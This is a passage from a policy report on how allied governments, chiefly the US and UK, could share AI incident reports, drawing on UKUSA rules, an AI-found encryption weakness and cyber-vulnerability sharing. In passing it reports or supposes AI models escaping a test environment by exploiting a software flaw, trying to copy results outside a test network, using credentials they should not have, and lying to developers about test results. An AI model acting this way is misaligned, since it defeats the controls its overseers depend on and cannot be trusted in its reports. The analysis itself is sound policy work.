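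Of the three, only the manufacturer can repair the controllers, but it is also the hardest to reach. The 1956 text bars anyone from giving information derived from signals intelligence to a person or body that will exploit it commercially, unless the other side consents "in each instance". Repairing a product is perhaps not commercial exploitation, though selling the repaired version might be. The clause would not apply to a warning based only on a developer's own tests, but it could if the NSA had added an intercept suggesting that a foreign government knew of the same attack.

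Under the 1961 agreement, classified material normally travels from one government to the other, but Britain may give it directly to an American-owned firm in Britain if the firm has the right clearance and the material is releasable. Google DeepMind, which is based in London and belongs to an American company, looks like the kind of firm this exception was meant for. But the exception is part of an annex on classified contracts and similar approved arrangements, so the government would first need such a contract or arrangement with the company.

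The developer wrote the original report and knows more about the model than anyone in the British government. GCHQ could ask the company general questions, but might not be free to explain why it was asking.

### Agreeing on consent in advance

A partner need not ask Washington each time it wants to pass on a report, because the originator can consent in advance. The UKUSA agreement seems to have moved in this direction. A November 1945 draft, released by the NSA, required each side to seek the other's agreement to any action with a third party. By 1956 the same clause began with an exception for anything laid down in a separate Appendix P. An exception like this lets the partners settle some cases by rule.

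Another provision in the 1956 papers would suit an AI warning better. If there was an urgent operational need and no secure line, staff could send some of the least sensitive intelligence unencrypted. Where possible, they were to word it as an order, so that a commander would know what to do but nobody could trace it to an intercept. GCHQ could have a similar standing permission to tell plant operators to disconnect a certain make of controller, without mentioning the AI model, its developer or the NSA.

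The two governments could agree in advance that a small, named group of cleared testers at an AI institute would receive any report on a dangerous capability. They could also agree on the wording a regulator may use in public. The developer could consent to sharing in its testing agreement, before it has an embarrassing incident to hide.

Consent in advance works best for reports that the sender would have released anyway. An American official can safely promise that Britain may always pass on the make of a vulnerable controller, but is unlikely to promise the same for a working attack that nobody has seen yet. The official will want to keep the right to refuse in surprising cases, which are a large share of the important ones in AI. The clause on commercial use reflects this caution, since requiring consent "in each instance" rules out a blanket promise.

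The two sides could narrow the gap by agreeing that GCHQ may pass a warning to the named testers unless the NSA objects within, say, two hours. Under ordinary originator control, GCHQ has to wait for the NSA's permission. The NSA would keep its veto, but someone there would have to be available and willing to use it before the deadline.

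## How Britain learned of an AI-found encryption weakness

At least one finding made with AI has already passed secretly from American companies to the British government. On 3 December 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed the discovery of a new weakness in encryption. According to Martin, Whitehouse told journalists that the centre had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. The case is direct evidence that an allied channel can carry news of a dangerous capability, although both governments have kept much about the case secret.

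### What the companies found

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, a common method, relies on the difficulty of finding which two large prime numbers someone multiplied together. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve these problems. Nobody has built one yet, but governments are already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics.

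In the months before December, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of today's encryption while testing unreleased models. The companies explained in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Every program that uses the same method has the same weakness, so repairing one program would not be enough. NIST's post-quantum standards do not have this weakness.

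The companies say they promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

They pointed out that American companies are not the only ones doing AI research. If two developers could find such weaknesses within months of each other, a third might do so in a country that would not tell the American or British government. That is a good reason to warn allies early, even when the companies that made the discovery are keeping it safe.

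### From the American warning to the joint statement

The public warning came on 2 December from the NSA, the cyber agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president. They wrote that the AI companies' discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA sounded more worried in its own release, which described the discoveries and quantum computing together as a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*).

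Both descriptions can be true. Matishak and Martin report the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can. A diplomatic cable that must stay secret for 20 years is therefore at risk today, even if nobody can decrypt it until 2030.

The agencies did not name the companies, the affected encryption or the methods of attack, which made their warning easy to exaggerate. Tangermann's headline overstated what the NSA had said, since the agency had not announced that anyone had broken a major protocol.

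The NCSC responded the same day, calling on British organizations to act urgently on its existing timetable for moving to post-quantum cryptography. Speaking to journalists the next day, Whitehouse called the discovery "new" and "valid" and confirmed that it concerned encryption in use. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer, but he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness. He said questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

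According to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026), the prime minister's office also publicly agreed with the NSA's assessment and described the danger as neither imminent nor pervasive. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries in the NSA's announcement were theirs, which answered one of the questions Whitehouse had left to the agency. They still withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates.

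Originator control would explain Whitehouse's refusal to answer, since the information belonged to the Americans. He may also have thought it polite to let the NSA answer. Either way, the classified briefing was useful because it let him publicly distinguish the American warning from the research Anthropic had published on 30 November.

### Anthropic's separate research on lattices

The research published on 30 November concerned the encryption meant to replace today's. Several of NIST's post-quantum standards rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding certain points in such a grid is extremely hard and, as far as anyone knows, hard for quantum computers too.

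Anthropic found a theoretical quantum attack on some problems involving lattices with extra structure, the type these standards use. Outside cryptographers examined it for the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) report *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG concluded that longer keys would add much less protection against quantum computers than experts had believed. At current key lengths, however, the attack would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible. The group recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography.

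Anthropic had shared this work with several of the cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publishing it. Britain needed no classified channel to learn the details, because the NCSC could read them when everyone else did. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reported the agency's advice that organizations should keep to their existing timelines.

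That report appeared around midday on 2 December, hours before the NSA's warning about the other discovery. If the NCSC already knew about that discovery, its officials were answering questions about one AI finding on encryption while saying nothing about a more pressing one. Allies that receive classified reports will sometimes have to stay silent like this, and it can make their public advice look complacent afterwards.

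### What each government told its own operators

The NSA gave the most urgent instructions to the owners, operators and suppliers of the most sensitive US government networks. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that these networks already faced a deadline on 1 January under the agency's own encryption rules. Websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies widely use some of the methods that the NSA told operators to find and remove. The list of methods is weak evidence about what was discovered, because the NSA had not approved any of them for these networks anyway.

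On 3 December, NIST (2026) advised other US organizations to "aggressively accelerate" the move. In June, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to protect the keys of their most important systems by 2030, protect those systems' digital signatures by 2031, and finish the move by 2035.

Britain did not change its dates. Whitehouse argued that the discovery should end any idea that they were optional. He also said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that reputable services and devices with automatic updates would get the stronger protection without their users doing anything.

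| Who gave the advice | Who should act | What they should do | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Operators and suppliers of the most sensitive US networks | Accelerate immediately; remove unapproved methods; use larger keys, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap | An existing deadline on 1 January 2027 |
| NIST | Public and private organizations | Accelerate, starting with high-risk and critical systems | No new date |
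| NCSC | British organizations | Act urgently on the existing timetable | End of 2030 for the highest-priority systems |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Canada's government and organizations | Treat the move as a priority; accelerate where the risk justifies it | 2031 for high-priority systems, 2035 for the rest |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | The two companies themselves | Move years earlier than planned | First half of 2027, with critical systems sooner |

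The two companies know more about the weaknesses than almost anyone, and they gave themselves by far the shortest general deadline. They may consider 2030 too late, or they may be able to update their modern software faster than a hospital or a railway can update its systems, or both. The Canadian centre points out that some older equipment cannot be updated, so its owners have to replace it.

It is hard to judge how much the classified channel changed in Britain. The NCSC would probably have published much the same advice if it had read only the American press release. The government may have acted faster on its own secret networks, where early warning would have been most valuable, but it would be unlikely to say so publicly.

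### Who else knew, and when

Whitehouse did not say when Britain learned of the discovery. If he described the sequence accurately, the classified message arrived before the public warning, so 2 December is the latest plausible date. The NCSC's response that day is consistent with advance notice but does not prove it, because a press office can write a short statement in an afternoon. Britain might have known for months or for a few hours.

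There is less evidence about the other members of the Five Eyes. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 3 December that Australian officials had joined American and British officials in urging a faster transition, but the Australians could have done so after reading the NSA's announcement.

Canada's cyber centre published guidance on 5 December, writing that AI research "could affect" the security of some encryption but that there was no evidence that AI had broadly compromised modern encryption. This is much more cautious than Whitehouse's "new" and "valid". The guidance does not mention a briefing from the United States. The Americans may have told Canada less, or Canada may have chosen to say less publicly.

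It is not publicly known whether New Zealand, NATO or the EU received a private warning. All of them had reason to want one, since they depend on encryption too. The companies could have told the EU's AI Office directly, but in their joint statement they mentioned reporting only to the US government. The EU requirement to report serious incidents probably would not have applied, because nobody had suffered harm.

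Some of the other missing facts matter for judging the channel:

- **The route.** The NSA may have told GCHQ directly, or one cyber agency may have told the other. Whitehouse's "US partner" could mean either, although he referred further questions to the NSA.
- **The detail.** Britain may have received the full attack or a paragraph summarizing it. British mathematicians may have checked the result before Whitehouse called it valid, or he may have relied on the NSA's judgment.
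- **The delay.** Neither company has published the date on which it found the weaknesses or told Washington, so outsiders cannot calculate how long any step took.
- **The readers in Britain.** GCHQ's codebreakers are the obvious recipients. Nobody has disclosed whether the UK AI Security Institute also saw the report.
- **The AI.** The message may have described only the mathematical weakness, without explaining which model found it or how.

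The last of these is the most important for AI incident reports. A codebreaker needs to know which encryption is weak and why, but an AI tester would want to know which model found the weakness, how much computing power and human help it needed, and whether a model already on sale could do the same. Whitehouse spoke about the algorithms and left the question of who had made the discovery to the NSA. He confirmed that the channel had carried a finding that a model helped to make, but he did not confirm that it had carried any facts about the model.

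### How far the case generalizes

The AI finding was unusually well suited to the NSA and GCHQ, which have exchanged codebreaking methods for 80 years and employ mathematicians who can judge an attack on encryption. Foreign governments and companies use the same encryption as everyone else, so the discovery may have fallen under the existing terms on codebreaking, without an official having to approve a new topic. Neither agency would have an established place for a report that a model could design a dangerous biological virus.

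A mathematical attack is also unusually easy to check from a distance. If the NSA sends the argument, a mathematician at GCHQ can work through it without using the model that found the attack. To check a report that a model sometimes disobeys instructions, British testers would need access to that model, the exact test conditions and perhaps hundreds of runs.

The remedy existed before the discovery, and many organizations were already installing it. They did not need the details of the attack, whereas the maker of the vulnerable industrial controllers probably would. There was also apparently time to consult, so the case provides no evidence that the channel could deliver a warning within hours.

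Anthropic and OpenAI had good reasons to cooperate. Their own systems use the vulnerable encryption, and the discovery demonstrates what their models can do. They found the weakness in tests designed to measure this ability, so they knew immediately that they had something to report. Companies have less to gain from reporting their models' misbehavior, and they may not notice it, as Anthropic's incidents of October 2026 showed.

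The NSA had more reason than usual to tell as few people as possible, because a signals agency can use a weakness in encryption to read foreign messages. It appears to have told Britain anyway, which suggests that a report's sensitivity alone is not enough to keep it from a close ally. But GCHQ also reads foreign messages and could offer the NSA help with the discovery. An ally with no codebreakers, or an AI security institute in another department, would have less to offer in return.

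No one has suggested that either model acted against its instructions. But if one of them had also tried to copy its results outside the test network, the developer would have had two things to report, the weakness in encryption and the model's attempt to get around its controls. The NSA could have sent GCHQ the mathematics through the same channel without mentioning the model's behavior, and a British codebreaker checking the calculations would have had no reason to ask about it.

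## What has limited the sharing of cyber vulnerabilities

Allied governments have much more practice at sharing warnings about software than about AI models. Most of these warnings concern vulnerabilities, flaws in a program or device that let an outsider do something its owner did not permit, such as copying files or stopping a machine. The record is mixed because spy agencies have kept some flaws for their own use, few organizations have contributed much to the main American sharing program, and details of flaws have leaked before everyone had fixed them.

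### Flaws that governments keep for themselves

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not know about and so has had no days to repair. When the NSA discovers one, it can tell the maker or use the flaw to spy on a foreign government. It can rarely do both for long, because the maker's repair protects the foreign government too. An equities process is a government's procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret.

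The American procedure is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Its original 2010 rules, the U.S. government's *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015), covered flaws that allies had reported as well as those that American officials had found. The rules were marked Secret and NOFORN, which bars release to foreign nationals. An ally could therefore report a flaw to the United States but could not read the rules for deciding what to do with it.

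For the first few years, most agencies did not follow the rules. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* cites Michael Daniel, a former cybersecurity adviser to President Obama, as saying that only the NSA reviewed flaws between 2010 and 2013, and only internally. The public learned of the process in 2014, when ODNI denied a news report that the NSA had secretly exploited Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software.

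The current charter is the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). It favors disclosure unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. Ten bodies sit on the review board: the CIA, ODNI, the White House budget office, and the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, provides the secretariat. Zero Day describes the steps:

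1. The agency that found the flaw sends the secretariat a description and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five days to explain how either choice would affect their work.
3. If the agencies disagree, the one that found the flaw can bring in experts to argue its case, and the board votes.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency has seven business days to carry it out.
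5. If the board keeps the flaw, it reconsiders every year. It must reconsider within one business day if the government learns that criminals or foreign adversaries are exploiting the flaw.

The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attack could do and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations. It also considers how disclosure would affect relations with companies and other countries. The White House argued in 2017 that the government needed to keep some flaws secret so it could act against very capable opponents who might otherwise go undetected.

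The board can tell only selected organizations about a flaw or limit how agencies use it, rather than telling everyone or no one. The same flexibility could help with AI incident reports.

According to Zero Day, the board does not review flaws that an agency bought under a nondisclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding, though the agency must still report them to the board's chair. If GCHQ gave the NSA a flaw in an American product on those terms, the NSA might be unable to tell the American company. A similar agreement about AI could let an ally report dangerous behavior by an American model but prevent American officials from telling the developer.

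### How many flaws the United States discloses

ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which has the most recent published count, reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws to software makers or the public in the fiscal year that ended in September 2023. Agencies submitted 29 of these for the first time that year. The other ten came from earlier years, so the board had previously decided to withhold them. ODNI does not know how many of the 39 the makers fixed, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

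The government has previously said that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. If that rate held for new submissions in 2023, the 29 disclosures would imply that the board kept about three others. Outsiders cannot check this, because ODNI has not published how many flaws the board reviewed or how many flaws agencies excluded from review. Even a few retained flaws could matter a great deal. Zero Day cites a 2017 RAND study, which found that one set of flaws had generally survived for seven years or more before anyone reported or accidentally removed them.

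Ten delayed disclosures are too few to show that the process works badly, but the lack of data on repairs is a serious weakness. Governments that share reports of AI incidents could make the same mistake by counting the reports they send to allies without checking whether anyone used them.

### The British and Canadian processes

GCHQ (2018) publicly acknowledged that it keeps a flaw secret when it judges that secrecy better serves national security. Its announcement came a year and two weeks after the American charter, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process*.

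The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*, from the office that oversees British surveillance powers, describes three bodies that may consider a flaw. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies assesses it first. An Equity Board then decides whether to keep it secret, with representatives of other departments attending as required. A senior civil servant, usually from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), chairs the board. The board can refer difficult cases to an oversight committee led by the head of the NCSC.

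GCHQ starts from the assumption that disclosing a vulnerability serves the national interest. According to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*, officials ask whether disclosure would harm national security, how much intelligence the flaw could provide, and what risk Britain and its allies would face if it stayed secret. They review each decision within 12 months, or sooner if new evidence appears. Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, said that disclosure can occasionally make a product's users less safe.

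The NCSC has more influence than any single defensive agency has on the American board, but it is also part of GCHQ. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, objected in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* that almost all the people deciding came from the intelligence community. Regulations have required IPCO to oversee the process since December 2022 (IPCO's *The Equities Process*); before that, it did so at GCHQ's request. In its 2019 inspection, IPCO found that decisions on individual flaws were careful, but questioned whether GCHQ was tracking the combined risk of all the flaws it kept secret.

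Under Canada's rules, CSE, the country's signals intelligence agency, asks whether an allied partner supplied the flaw and has already assessed it under a similar process. This avoids repeating work, but it could lead one country to repeat another's mistake. If the US government decided to keep a flaw secret because few Americans used the product, Canadian officials would still need to check how many Canadians used it.

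### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows file sharing. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organizations had not installed it. In May, ransomware called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding payment.

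The attack disrupted hospitals in Britain's National Health Service and cost the service an estimated £92 million, according to ITPro. *Cyber Superstorms* attributes both WannaCry and NotPetya, a destructive attack in June, to the Shadow Brokers' leak. Criminals and hostile governments had therefore used an American secret to harm one of America's closest allies. It is not publicly known whether GCHQ knew about the tool, but even if it did, British hospitals could not have fixed a flaw that nobody had told them about.

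Critics of equities processes often cite WannaCry to argue that governments should tell software makers about vulnerabilities immediately. Earlier disclosure would have given hospitals longer to act, but WannaCry succeeded after the patch was available. Someone still has to install a patch, just as someone would have to take the precautions in an AI incident report.

### Would governments keep AI findings for their own use?

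They would have the same temptation whenever a model found flaws in other people's software. Flaws that the NSA finds through its early access to new models could fall under the nondisclosure terms of that access.

But a government has less control over a flaw when an AI developer found it first. The developer can tell the software's maker directly, unless officials persuade it to stay quiet. Another developer may also find the same flaw soon, as happened with the encryption weaknesses, and the case for keeping a flaw secret is weaker when the secret is unlikely to last.

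*After the Flood* (2026), by Daniel and the cyber policy scholar Jason Healey, argues that the American process for keeping flaws secret has to change because AI will find so many more of them. A board that votes on individual cases could manage dozens a year but would struggle with thousands.

A model's misbehavior is usually less useful to a spy than a software vulnerability. The NSA gains little by hiding that an American model sometimes uses credentials it should not have. But it might gain a lot from a method that reliably makes a Chinese model reveal its users' data, and would then have a reason to withhold a report of it from allies, or at least from the public. The American, British and Canadian processes for deciding whether to disclose vulnerabilities cover flaws in technology and have no category for a model's abilities, so the agency that receives a report of a dangerous capability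 could decide by itself what to do with it.

### A sharing program that shrank

CISA created Automated Indicator Sharing, its machine-readable exchange of signs of cyberattacks, in 2016. Joining is free and voluntary, and members include federal agencies, companies, local governments and foreign government partners. It is one of the few unclassified systems that can automatically pass an American company's warning to an ally.

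The figures in this table come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security. They combine indicators and defensive measures.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | Not given |
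| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10,281,582 |

Participation in the program fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. In 2024 the volume of indicators recovered, but almost entirely because of one cybersecurity platform that joined in March. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the program's public collection and 83% of those in the federal collection.

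The 2022 collapse also happened mainly because one federal partner, which had shared about nine million indicators, stopped taking part. The federal collection shrank by 99%. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reported that the partner left over security concerns. The inspector general also blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors (quoted in The Record). CISA was still working on a strategy in 2025.

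The program had problems even while it was growing. DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA made limited progress in improving the quality of the information it shared during 2019 and 2020, the two years before participation collapsed. Few members contributed indicators, and CISA lacked staff for outreach and training. A company that joins mainly to receive warnings has little reason to stay if most of those warnings aren't useful.

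Participants' current views are harder to judge. The inspector general asked 135 participants for feedback, and only ten replied, none of them federal agencies. Those ten found the program useful, but participants who value a program are more likely to respond, so this is weak evidence that the other 125 agreed.

The program costs about $1 million a month, and CISA has said it has no near-term plans to close it. CISA also maintained 1,991 active security clearances for people in the private sector in 2024, up from 1,819 a year earlier. If some of these people worked at power companies or AI developers, officials could show them a classified report without first writing an unclassified version.

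### Few contributors, then too many flaws

Because there are so few frontier developers, a program for AI incident reports would depend on a handful of contributors from the start. If one left, a government could lose most of what it knew about a class of models. If a security company stopped sharing indicators, CISA could in principle get them from another company that saw the same attacks, but no one else could supply OpenAI's records of its own tests.

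An AI program would not need millions of entries, though. Ten detailed reports a year could be valuable if they described serious incidents and reached people who could act. A better measure of success would be how many recipients changed something after reading a report, which neither the disclosure count nor the indicator figures show.

AI is also creating the opposite problem for cyber agencies, which is too many disclosures. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that monthly public disclosures of software flaws doubled in 2026. Half of the flaws AI discovered allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's computer from a distance. Defenders now need help deciding which fixes to install first.

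The American clearinghouse for AI-found flaws is supposed to provide that help. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, complained in June that the executive order did not explain how the flaws would reach defenders. The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, and two weeks later the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) said important questions were still open. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government had promised too much but that the program could help organizations set priorities.

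If Gold Eagle also accepted reports of AI misbehavior, those reports would compete for attention with thousands of software flaws that need urgent repair. A separate queue staffed by people who understand AI models would be safer.

### Liability and the 2015 law

An incident report can become evidence against the company that sent it, and competitors that exchange warnings may worry about breaking antitrust law. Congress tried to reduce these fears with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

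The Act makes sharing voluntary and requires companies to remove personal information not directly related to the threat. In return, it protects them from lawsuits over sharing indicators and defensive measures in the approved way, lets competitors exchange them without breaking antitrust law, and exempts the shared information from public records requests. Customers can still sue a company whose carelessness caused a break-in, because the protection covers only the sharing.

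The law expired on 30 September 2025, during a budget dispute that shut down much of the federal government. Congress restored it in November and has since renewed it through temporary extensions, the latest of which ends on 11 December 2026. Lawyers therefore cannot tell a company whether the protection will cover a report it sends after that date.

DHS OIG recorded that CISA's officials expected companies to share less information if the Act expired. But most of the fall in participation happened between 2020 and 2023, when the Act was fully in force. Fear of liability may deter some companies, but the Act's protection from it was not enough to prevent that fall. Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, reported that an earlier joint review by several inspectors general found sharing under the Act "adequate" despite significant remaining barriers. It added that companies facing new reporting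 duties wanted to know whether agencies could use their reports meaningfully.

AI developers have at least as much to fear from lawsuits, and the Act would protect only some of their reports because it covers information about threats to computer systems. A report that a model broke into a hospital's network would probably be covered, because it describes a method of attack and the weakness that allowed it. A report that a model lied to its developer about the results of a test probably would not be, unless the lie helped the model defeat a security control.

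To get the lawsuit protection, a company sharing with the federal government must also generally use the process run by the Department of Homeland Security. The NSA, the White House task force and the AI institute at NIST are all outside that department. The Act also does not protect sharing with foreign governments, so a developer that called GCHQ directly would have to rely on a contract or on GCHQ's discretion. Congress could fix this by adding AI incidents to the Act and naming the offices, including allied ones, that may receive reports of them.

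### Leaks before a repair is ready

People who find a flaw usually tell the maker privately and agree not to disclose it publicly until a fix is ready. This period is called an embargo, and 90 days is a common limit. In the meantime, the maker may warn selected customers or security companies. Each one it warns can start protecting people sooner but might also leak the information.

In 2025, Microsoft investigated whether a leak from its early-warning program for security companies had helped Chinese hackers exploit flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software. It then stopped giving some Chinese members of the program working examples of attacks, and instead sent them written descriptions when it released the fix to the public. Intelligence agencies similarly remove sensitive details from reports before sharing them, which they call sanitization.

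Waiting for the official announcement can also do harm, and an embargo does little good once attackers know about the flaw. In September 2026, attackers were already exploiting flaws in Citrix NetScaler, which many organizations use to manage remote access to their networks. Kapko (2026) reported in *Citrix patches actively exploited NetScaler zero-days after a weekend of unofficial warnings* that customers had to rely on unofficial warnings for a weekend before Citrix issued patches, and that the official warning came too late for some of them.

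### The EU's duty to report exploited flaws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires companies to tell governments about some of these secrets sooner. Since 11 September 2026, makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the flaw, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The reports go to a national cyber response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes them to its counterparts in other member states where the product is sold.

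In a 2023 open letter, dozens of cybersecurity experts objected to an early draft. They warned that many government agencies would hold details of unpatched flaws, which hackers could steal and some governments might use for spying. They also feared that independent researchers would stop reporting flaws to companies if the companies had to tell governments so quickly. WannaCry lends weight to the concern about theft, since the NSA had also failed to keep a flaw secret.

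The final law kept the 24-hour deadline but allows a national team to delay passing on a report for justified security reasons. It also limits the reporting duty to flaws that someone is already exploiting, so at least one attacker knows about each of them. This makes the duty easier to defend than a rule requiring every unrepaired flaw to be reported to a government. It is too early to tell whether the new system has prevented attacks or leaked details.

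The Act would rarely produce an AI incident report. It defines an actively exploited flaw as one that a "malicious actor" has used without the owner's permission. If a model exploited a flaw during a test that went wrong, the software's maker could argue that nobody malicious was involved. The maker might report the flaw anyway, but the report could leave out the model.

Early reporting is less dangerous for some AI findings than for software flaws. If an unreleased model has a dangerous ability, the developer can keep the model on its own computers, and anyone who stole the report would need a comparable model to use the information. The risk rises as rival models catch up. For models whose weights anyone can download, an embargo may have no natural end, because the developer cannot fix the copies people already have.

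### Where sharing has worked

Allied cyber agencies have been most successful at publishing joint warnings about flaws that attackers already know. In November 2024, for example, the NSA announced an annual advisory on the flaws that attackers had exploited most often in 2023 (NSA, 2024). It wrote the advisory with CISA and other domestic and foreign partners, including the cyber agencies of the other Five Eyes countries. The advisory warned that attackers were increasingly using zero-days to break into organizations' networks.

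This kind of warning avoids most of the obstacles. Each flaw has a number in a public catalog, so British and Australian engineers know they are discussing the same one. Repairs usually exist, and repeating that a flaw is dangerous reveals little to attackers who already exploit it. The advisory came out more than ten months after the end of the year it covered, but the delay was acceptable because many organizations had still not installed the repairs.

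The agencies have also disclosed useful flaws. In 2019 the NCSC told Microsoft about BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that could have let malicious software spread from computer to computer, much as EternalBlue had. In January 2020 the NSA reported a flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates, which could have let attackers pass off malicious software as legitimate. Microsoft fixed both flaws and publicly credited the agencies. These cases show that a spy agency can give up a useful flaw to protect the public, but not how often it keeps one secret.

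AI security institutes could publish their own version of the annual advisory without waiting for new laws, listing the forms of misbehavior that developers reported most often and the precautions that worked. This would be much easier than sending urgent warnings about unreleased models, and would give the institutes practice in describing incidents in the same terms.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) makes a related case for collecting reports of harm after a model's release. Even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious problem, so governments need to learn what goes wrong in practice. Existing regulators could often address the reported problems without new AI-specific powers.

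### How a model's behavior differs from a software flaw

Cyber agencies can share vulnerabilities because a recipient can usually check the claim and act on it. Reports about AI models often lack one or both of these advantages.

| | Software flaw | Model behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying it | A public catalog number and a list of affected versions | The model's exact version, instructions, tools and permissions |
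| Checking it | Many people can test a copy of the software | May need access that only the developer can give, and many runs |
| Repairing it | The maker changes the faulty code | The developer may have to retrain the model or add safeguards around it |
| Delivering the repair | Each owner usually has to install it | The developer can update a model on its own servers at once, but cannot recall downloaded copies |
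| Confirming the repair | Repeat the attack and see whether it fails | Run many tests, which may still miss rare cases |
| Protecting users meanwhile | Disconnect the product or block the attack | Restrict the model's permissions or use another model |

An attack on a software flaw often works every time under the same conditions, but an AI model can respond differently to the same instructions. A small change in the model's tools may also make a behavior disappear. To check a report of rare misbehavior, like the invented one about stray credentials, a tester will need the developer's records and enough computing time to test the model thoroughly.

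Limited access can also make reports about unreleased AI models harder to check than reports of software or hardware flaws. Security researchers around the world can buy the same router or download the same program, and many look for flaws in them for a living. With an unreleased model, an allied government may have to trust the company's account of it, or ask the US government to vouch for that account.

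Fixing a model is also less certain than fixing software. A programmer can add a missing check to code and explain why the attack no longer works, but a developer who trains a model not to use credentials it happens to find may see the behavior stop in every test without knowing whether it will return in a new situation. People outside the company usually can't correct the model, although users can reduce the harm by giving it fewer permissions.

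An AI model can be easier to fix than software installed on users' computers. WannaCry spread through computers whose owners had not installed a two-month-old patch. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can replace it for every customer in an afternoon, so warning the developer could protect more people than warning thousands of users. But many products use models from other companies. Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure expert, told Zero Day that even software makers struggle to learn where resellers have embedded their code, and an AI developer could have the same difficulty with its older models.

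Software flaws and dangerous model behavior differ in degree. Some software flaws appear only under rare conditions, and owners of old equipment may never receive a repair. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that unsupported old systems are a growing risk, and that governments, software makers and infrastructure operators should coordinate disclosure internationally. Officials who have protected a power station with a flaw that nobody can repair already know much of what they would need to handle a misbehaving model. They would disconnect what they could and watch the rest closely.

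A single AI incident may need two kinds of report, one on the software flaw and one on the models' behavior. After OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment in July 2026, the maker of the software they had exploited could fix the flaw without knowing much about the models. Other AI developers needed to know why the models had broken out and whether their own might do the same. Existing vulnerability channels suit the first kind of report but have no established recipient for the second.

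### What AI security experts want to fix first

AI security specialists consider the lack of such a channel one of the field's most important problems. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. The participants ranked "advance information and incident sharing" second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI. They wanted dedicated, trusted systems to carry threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons between AI developers, other companies and government.

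Sharing ranked only sixth for cost-effectiveness. Frameworks and playbooks for responding to AI security incidents ranked third, which suggests the participants saw them as a cheaper place to start. Sharing and response depend on each other, because companies may stop sending reports that nobody acts on.

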